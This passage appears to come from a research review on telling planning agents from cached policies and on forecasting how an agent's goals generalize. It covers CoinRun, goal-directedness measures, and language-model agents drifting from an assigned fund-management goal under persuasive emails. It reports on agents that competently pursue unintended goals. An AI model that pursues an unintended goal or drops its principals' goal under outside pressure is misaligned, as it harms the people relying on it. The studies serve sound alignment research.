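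Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The goals have no time limit, so after choosing a side of the bet, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the required events have happened. Its first move depends on a transition probability, but its later moves require no foresight. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

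The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, so it is closer to reward revaluation than to transition revaluation. An agent could satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still fail when A and B swap destinations. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

Training experiments show that a model can be good at acting or predicting without being good at both, at least over a narrow range of tasks. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model on ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects. Some copies learned to predict the next observation, some learned to complete tasks, and some learned prediction first and then tasks. Without either kind of training, the model completed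 17.7% of tasks. Prediction training alone raised this to 32.7%, task training alone to 78.3%, and prediction training followed by task training to 84.4%.

The copies trained only on tasks became worse than the untrained model at predicting the next observation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since household tasks are a small set of goals and a model's choices may depend on knowledge that it can't express in words. But it shows that a large improvement in an agent's success is poor evidence that its explicit predictions have improved.

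Xu and colleagues also compared how each kind of training changed the weights. Both sets of changes responded to similar input patterns but produced almost unrelated output patterns. Removing the prediction training's 500 main output patterns from the later task training did not hurt performance. One kind of learning therefore need not overwrite the other, which may be why the copies with both kinds of training kept most of their skill at prediction. None of this shows whether the agent predicts the results of its options before choosing one.

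### What behaviour and internals can each establish

Behavioural tests such as revaluation can show that a piece of knowledge affects what an agent does, and they work on any agent, even one whose weights are secret. Failures are harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that it may also have useful information that doesn't affect its choice.

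Probes can detect such information, but researchers have to guess in advance what to look for. If Bush and colleagues had trained probes only for whole-board plans, they might have found nothing and concluded that the agent didn't plan. A failed probe is weak evidence that a plan is absent. Richens and colleagues point out that a successful probe can also leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or partly in both, because the probe learns from labelled examples. Their extraction method avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices.

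That method might also help with planners that misunderstand the task. If an agent chooses nearly as well as its own beliefs allow, the method recovers the transition probabilities the agent believes, even if they are false. An experimenter could then fit a model that uses those beliefs instead of assuming the agent's beliefs are correct, which would address one problem Feher da Silva and Hare identified in the two-step task. The method would not help with an agent that has correct beliefs but uses them inconsistently.

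The strongest design would combine a revaluation test with an edit to the network's activations. In Sokoban, an experimenter could decode the agent's plan, block the planned route with a wall, and check whether the decoded plan changes before the agent moves. In a second run, the experimenter would add the same wall but patch the activations for the old plan back in at every tick. If the agent adjusts in the first run and heads for the wall in the second, its adjustment depended on revising the plan. Varying the number of ticks between the change and the first move would show how much computation the revision needs. If the agent adjusted just as well with almost no extra ticks and the old plan still in place, a cached response to the new board would be the better explanation.

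## Would the weight forecast how an agent's goals generalize?

Evidence that an agent plans would be more useful if it helped to predict what the agent does in situations unlike its training. The argument that the model-based weight could do this has three steps:

- A cached policy repeats responses that training rewarded, so in a new situation it should fail or drift.
- A planner works out its actions afresh, so it should pursue whatever goal it represents by whatever means the new situation offers.
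- An agent with a high weight should therefore stay competent in a new situation, even if its goal is the wrong one.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can be more dangerous than plain incompetence, which causes accidents, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that training can produce an agent that competently pursues an unintended goal when two sufficiently different goals fit the training situations equally well.

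### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still played well but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

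Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds like partial success. But a script that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. With so many levels, the gap of 3.6 points isn't chance, but it may only mean that the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. (The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these two figures don't depend on it.)

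When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But a similar maze agent kept heading for the corner where its reward used to be until training had spread the reward over quite a large region.

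### A planner with the wrong goal, or a stored rule?

A planner whose goal is the right-hand end would run past the coin, and so would an agent that has no goal and only a cached policy of moving right and jumping over obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't distinguish planning from following a cached policy. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with its probability if the policy was chosen without regard to any reward. They tested this on a small grid. For a policy that kept going to the goal's old position, the path was about 8 million times as probable under the reward explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, the other explanation fit better. The calculation distinguishes competent from incompetent behaviour, but a stored rule that leads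 to the top corner from every square produces the same path as a planner heading there.

The CoinRun network has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each situation. In one experiment, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got that far. The actor was therefore not planning by looking ahead to the critic's values, though it might still have had a goal of its own, such as getting as far right as possible.

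Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The Sokoban agent shows that model-free training can produce something like such a network. But that agent was recurrent and made several passes through its network before each move, whereas their CoinRun agent made one.

### Changes that would separate them

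An experimenter could block the direct route with a high wall and put a ladder further back to the left. A planner heading for the right-hand end should turn round and use the ladder, while an agent with a cached "go right" policy should keep jumping at the wall. The training levels must not contain such detours, or the agent could have cached the detour too. The wall and the ladder are both visible, so this test works with the network's weights frozen.

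The test would be harder to pass with a cached response if the change were hidden. Suppose each level has a blue door that leads close to the right-hand end and a red door that leads back to the start. After training, the experimenter swaps their destinations and lets the agent learn this only from runs that begin inside a doorway. The agent then plays from the start of the level. To learn about the swap, the network needs either a memory or further training on those short runs, as in the LoCA test. A second copy should get the same extra training with the doors unchanged, in case the training itself affects the agent's choices.

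| Test | Planner whose goal is the right-hand end | Planner whose goal is the coin | Cached "go right" policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle of the level | runs past it | takes it | runs past it |
| Coin at the end, ladder to the left | goes back for the ladder | goes back for the ladder | jumps at the wall |
| Coin at the end, doors swapped | takes the red door | takes the red door | takes the blue door |

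Forecasting how an agent's goals generalize requires knowing both its goal and how it plans. Moving the coin reveals only the goal, and the ladder and the doors reveal only the planning.

A reward change is less useful here than it was with rats, because making a rat ill changes what it wants, whereas changing the reward signal doesn't change what a trained network pursues until further training has altered the network. The experimenter could attach a penalty to the right-hand end, let the agent experience it from nearby, and then start the agent at the left. If the agent stops short, it has used what it learned in one place to change its choices in another. If it carries on, it might be acting from habit, or it might be a planner whose goal is to reach the right-hand end regardless of the reward there.

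### Stored rules can travel well

The agent handled the CoinRun test levels competently, though all of them were new to it. If its policy was cached, it did not fail or drift on these levels. A cached response works wherever the features that trigger it still appear and the response still suits them.

The features that matter can be hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third environment, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A low weight therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent with the wrong goal will be harmlessly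 incompetent.

A model-free agent may also encode more about its environment than its behaviour reveals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Goldie, Richens and colleagues (2026) prove that the action values of an agent trained on enough different rewards contain an accurate world model. The model can be recovered by running the planner's calculation backwards. Suppose action A can lead only to state a, worth 10 under one reward, or state b, worth 0, and the agent's stored value for A is 7. If we ignore discounting, action A must lead to state a 70% of the time. With ten possible next states, nine suitably different rewards would give enough equations to work out all the probabilities.

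Goldie and colleagues tried their method on Reacher, the simulated arm, using an agent that had trained only to reach positions. They extracted its world model and trained a new policy entirely inside that model. The new policy was close to optimal on goals that involved velocity. The original agent had not used this knowledge to plan, but adding a planner, or a little more training, might make it far more adaptable than one would expect from its weight.

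### Planners can be wrong about the new situation

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's choices in a new situation may be impossible to predict even if we know that it plans and what its goal is.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of both exactly. The AI then moves to patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. In training, hidden causes such as a patient's fitness affected both blood pressure and recovery, so the data don't determine what happens when a drug sets blood pressure regardless of those causes. Two world models can fit the training data equally well, and the table shows the share of patients with a good outcome under each.

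| World model | Training patients: treatment 0, treatment 1 | Patients on the drug: treatment 0, treatment 1 | Planner's choice for patients on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | treatment 1 |
| Other | 40%, 60% | 80%, 40% | treatment 0 |

A planner with either world model would make the same choices throughout training and would have a weight of 1 on any valid test. But its choice of treatment for the new patients would depend on which model it had, and one of the two choices would be a mistake.

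Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the observer takes the probability in the training data of healthy blood pressure and a good outcome with treatment 1, and adds the probability of healthy blood pressure and a bad outcome with treatment 0. If the sum is more than 1, a planner can't prefer treatment 0. Here it is only 0.6, so the test doesn't rule out treatment 0. The sum can exceed 1 only if healthy blood pressure was common in training, so the forecast is weakest for the least familiar conditions.

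### What the weight leaves out

The weight does not measure the agent's goal. A planner aiming for the coin and a planner aiming for the right-hand end both have a weight of 1. Worse, the hybrid model assumes that the agent's goal is the experimenter's reward, which is what is in doubt.

An agent in the two-step task might have the real goal of reaching state a, perhaps because earlier training rewarded that colour. If it plans perfectly, it picks A on every trial, whether or not the previous trial was rewarded. All four stay probabilities are then 100%, so reward and transition don't interact, and the hybrid model would treat the choices as stickiness. The agent most likely to misgeneralize competently could therefore score as one that hardly plans.

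The weight may also change between the test and the situation we care about. In people, it rises with the stakes when planning improves rewards, and long practice may replace planning with rules that look like planning. A language agent tested on an unfamiliar game with nothing at stake could behave differently in a job it has done thousands of times.

The small size of the two-step task is another obstacle. An agent that searches the whole of that task might look only two steps ahead in a software project and rely on cached judgement for the rest. The goals it pursued there would then depend heavily on the values stored in the cache. A test of planning depth on a realistically sized task would be more relevant than w.

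### Forecasting goals from training history

The agent's training may be a better guide to its goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents trained on one object, such as a red cross, and others on one object and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

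They gave every object a score for each agent, so that

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + exp(score of Y − score of X))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted with 89.7% accuracy which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Nothing in training required preferences between new objects to be this consistent.

To forecast the scores, Brown and Young give each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a value. An object's score is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal raises that sum to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 3, all values start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1.5 each. If the same agent is then trained on a red ring, the ring starts with a score of 1.5 because it is red. Training splits the missing 1.5 equally between the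 ring's two features, so "red" rises to 2.25 and "ring" to 0.75, while "cross" stays at 1.5. If this agent then chooses between a blue cross and a blue ring, it picks the cross about 68% of the time, even though its most recent training was on a ring.

The real agents behaved roughly this way. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, and when both goals shared a feature, it hindered the learning of new ones. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The full method allows some features to be easier for the network to learn than others. It has 57 settings, which Brown and Young fitted jointly to 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. The experiments also used only one kind of network in one kind of maze.

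None of these forecasts used any information about whether the agents plan. An agent with a stored tendency to approach crosses would get the same scores as a planner whose goal was crosses. These agents would make a good test of the forecasting argument. Researchers could measure how each one responds to a detour or a revaluation, add the result to Brown and Young's method, and see whether the method then predicts behaviour in new mazes better. If it doesn't, the measurement adds no predictive value beyond the training history, at least in this setting.

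### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal without first asking how it chooses its actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

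Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The researchers take the goal "get the cheese" and, for every possible success rate, find the most random policy that achieves it. The policy that best predicts this mouse's moves also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The logarithm of the probability it gives to those moves averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

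An easy goal provides less evidence of goal-directedness, since many policies achieve it by accident. In a small grid with a cliff, widening the target from one square to three lowered the best policy's MEG from 37.8 to 16.8. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when MacDermott and colleagues searched for the goal that best explained the same behaviour instead of assuming the official one. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour looked like strong pursuit of just those squares.

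MEG can therefore help to identify a goal, which w can't. But in the CoinRun training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the two possible goals predict the agent's behaviour equally well. MEG distinguishes them only after the coin has moved. It also gives a planner and a cached policy the same score if they act alike. The score also depends heavily on what counts as a goal. If a policy's own actions can count, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

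Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. Their measure is

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance expected from full use of abilities − random performance)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is the 2 cm it gained over random divided by the 3 cm it could have gained, or 0.67. The researchers estimate how well the model should do by testing each skill separately and then simulating an agent that uses all of them fully.

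Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did four such tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Prompting one of the models to try hard helped, but didn't close the gap. The ranking of the models stayed fairly similar across tasks, which suggests that results on one task can help predict results on another.

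The models left part of the same skill unused in a larger task, so a value of w measured on a small game may not apply elsewhere. These models are now several generations old, and the experiment excluded reasoning models because they tended to invent the environment's replies. It also tested only goals stated in the prompt. A model might take too few measurements because it was trained to keep its answers short, and Everitt and colleagues point out that their score doesn't measure the pursuit of such trained goals.

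Arghal and colleagues did find signs of an unintended tendency in GPT-OSS-20B. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as expected if the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental details. The researchers then added a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

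The researchers also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map of the grid. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on the map that a probe decoded from its activations, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. This could mean that the model often pursued the right goal with an inaccurate map. But overall its moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, and patching changed its choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so part of the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the model.

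The key raises the same difficulty as the coin. A planner that values keys slightly for their own sake would take the path with the key, and so would a model with a stored tendency to move towards keys. Swapping the key for an unfamiliar object that the prompt describes as a key would help show whether the choice of path depends on the word "key" or on what keys usually do.

### Coherent planners or many learned responses?

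Some researchers expect advanced agents to plan coherently and pursue fairly stable goals across very different situations. Others expect them to act from a large collection of learned responses, each tied to the contexts in which training rewarded it. The forecasting argument matters most if the first group is right, because one measured goal could then explain much of an agent's behaviour.

The best argument for coherent planning is that no agent can store an answer for every combination of goals and circumstances, so training that rewards success across long and varied tasks should favour an agent that works answers out. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it links competence at long goals to an accurate world model. Brown and Young's maze experiments also lend some support, because the agents showed consistent preferences even though such simple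 agents had no obvious need for them.

Richens and colleagues trace the opposing view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. An agent that can always look at its surroundings may need only good responses to what it sees. Many AI systems trained without an explicit world model have since become capable at a wide range of tasks. The CoinRun actor and critic valued different things after the same training, which also fits poorly with the idea that an agent has one goal.

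Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for context-bound responses in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each to pursue one goal, such as maximising profits. The models then received emails and news articles that promoted a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never instructed them to change goals. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that goes to investments serving the original goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

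When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A planner could produce this result if it also cared about pleasing the people who wrote the emails. Planning makes it harder to explain why drift increased when the models had first spent longer on a temporary goal, and why it was linked to a growing tendency to continue earlier patterns in the text. But a more forceful statement of the goal reduced drift in every model, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Those models date from 2024, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

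Better evidence would come from cases in which the two views predict different things.

| Observation | Favours coherent planners | Favours context-bound responses |
|---|---|---|
| An agent learns locally that a familiar route now leads elsewhere | it changes its earlier choices at once | it repeats the old route until that fails |
| The same trade-off appears in a game, an office task and a conversation | one set of preferences predicts all three | each setting needs its own |
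| Training continues on longer and more varied tasks | irrelevant cues lose their pull | new cues acquire a pull of their own |
| Researchers edit a goal they have found in the network | behaviour changes in unrelated settings too | behaviour changes only in similar settings |

An agent could plan well in every setting but pursue a different goal in each, because training tied its goals, rather than its actions, to particular contexts. A high weight on planning would then correctly forecast that the agent would be competent in a new setting, but not which goal it would pursue there, because that would depend on the setting's features.
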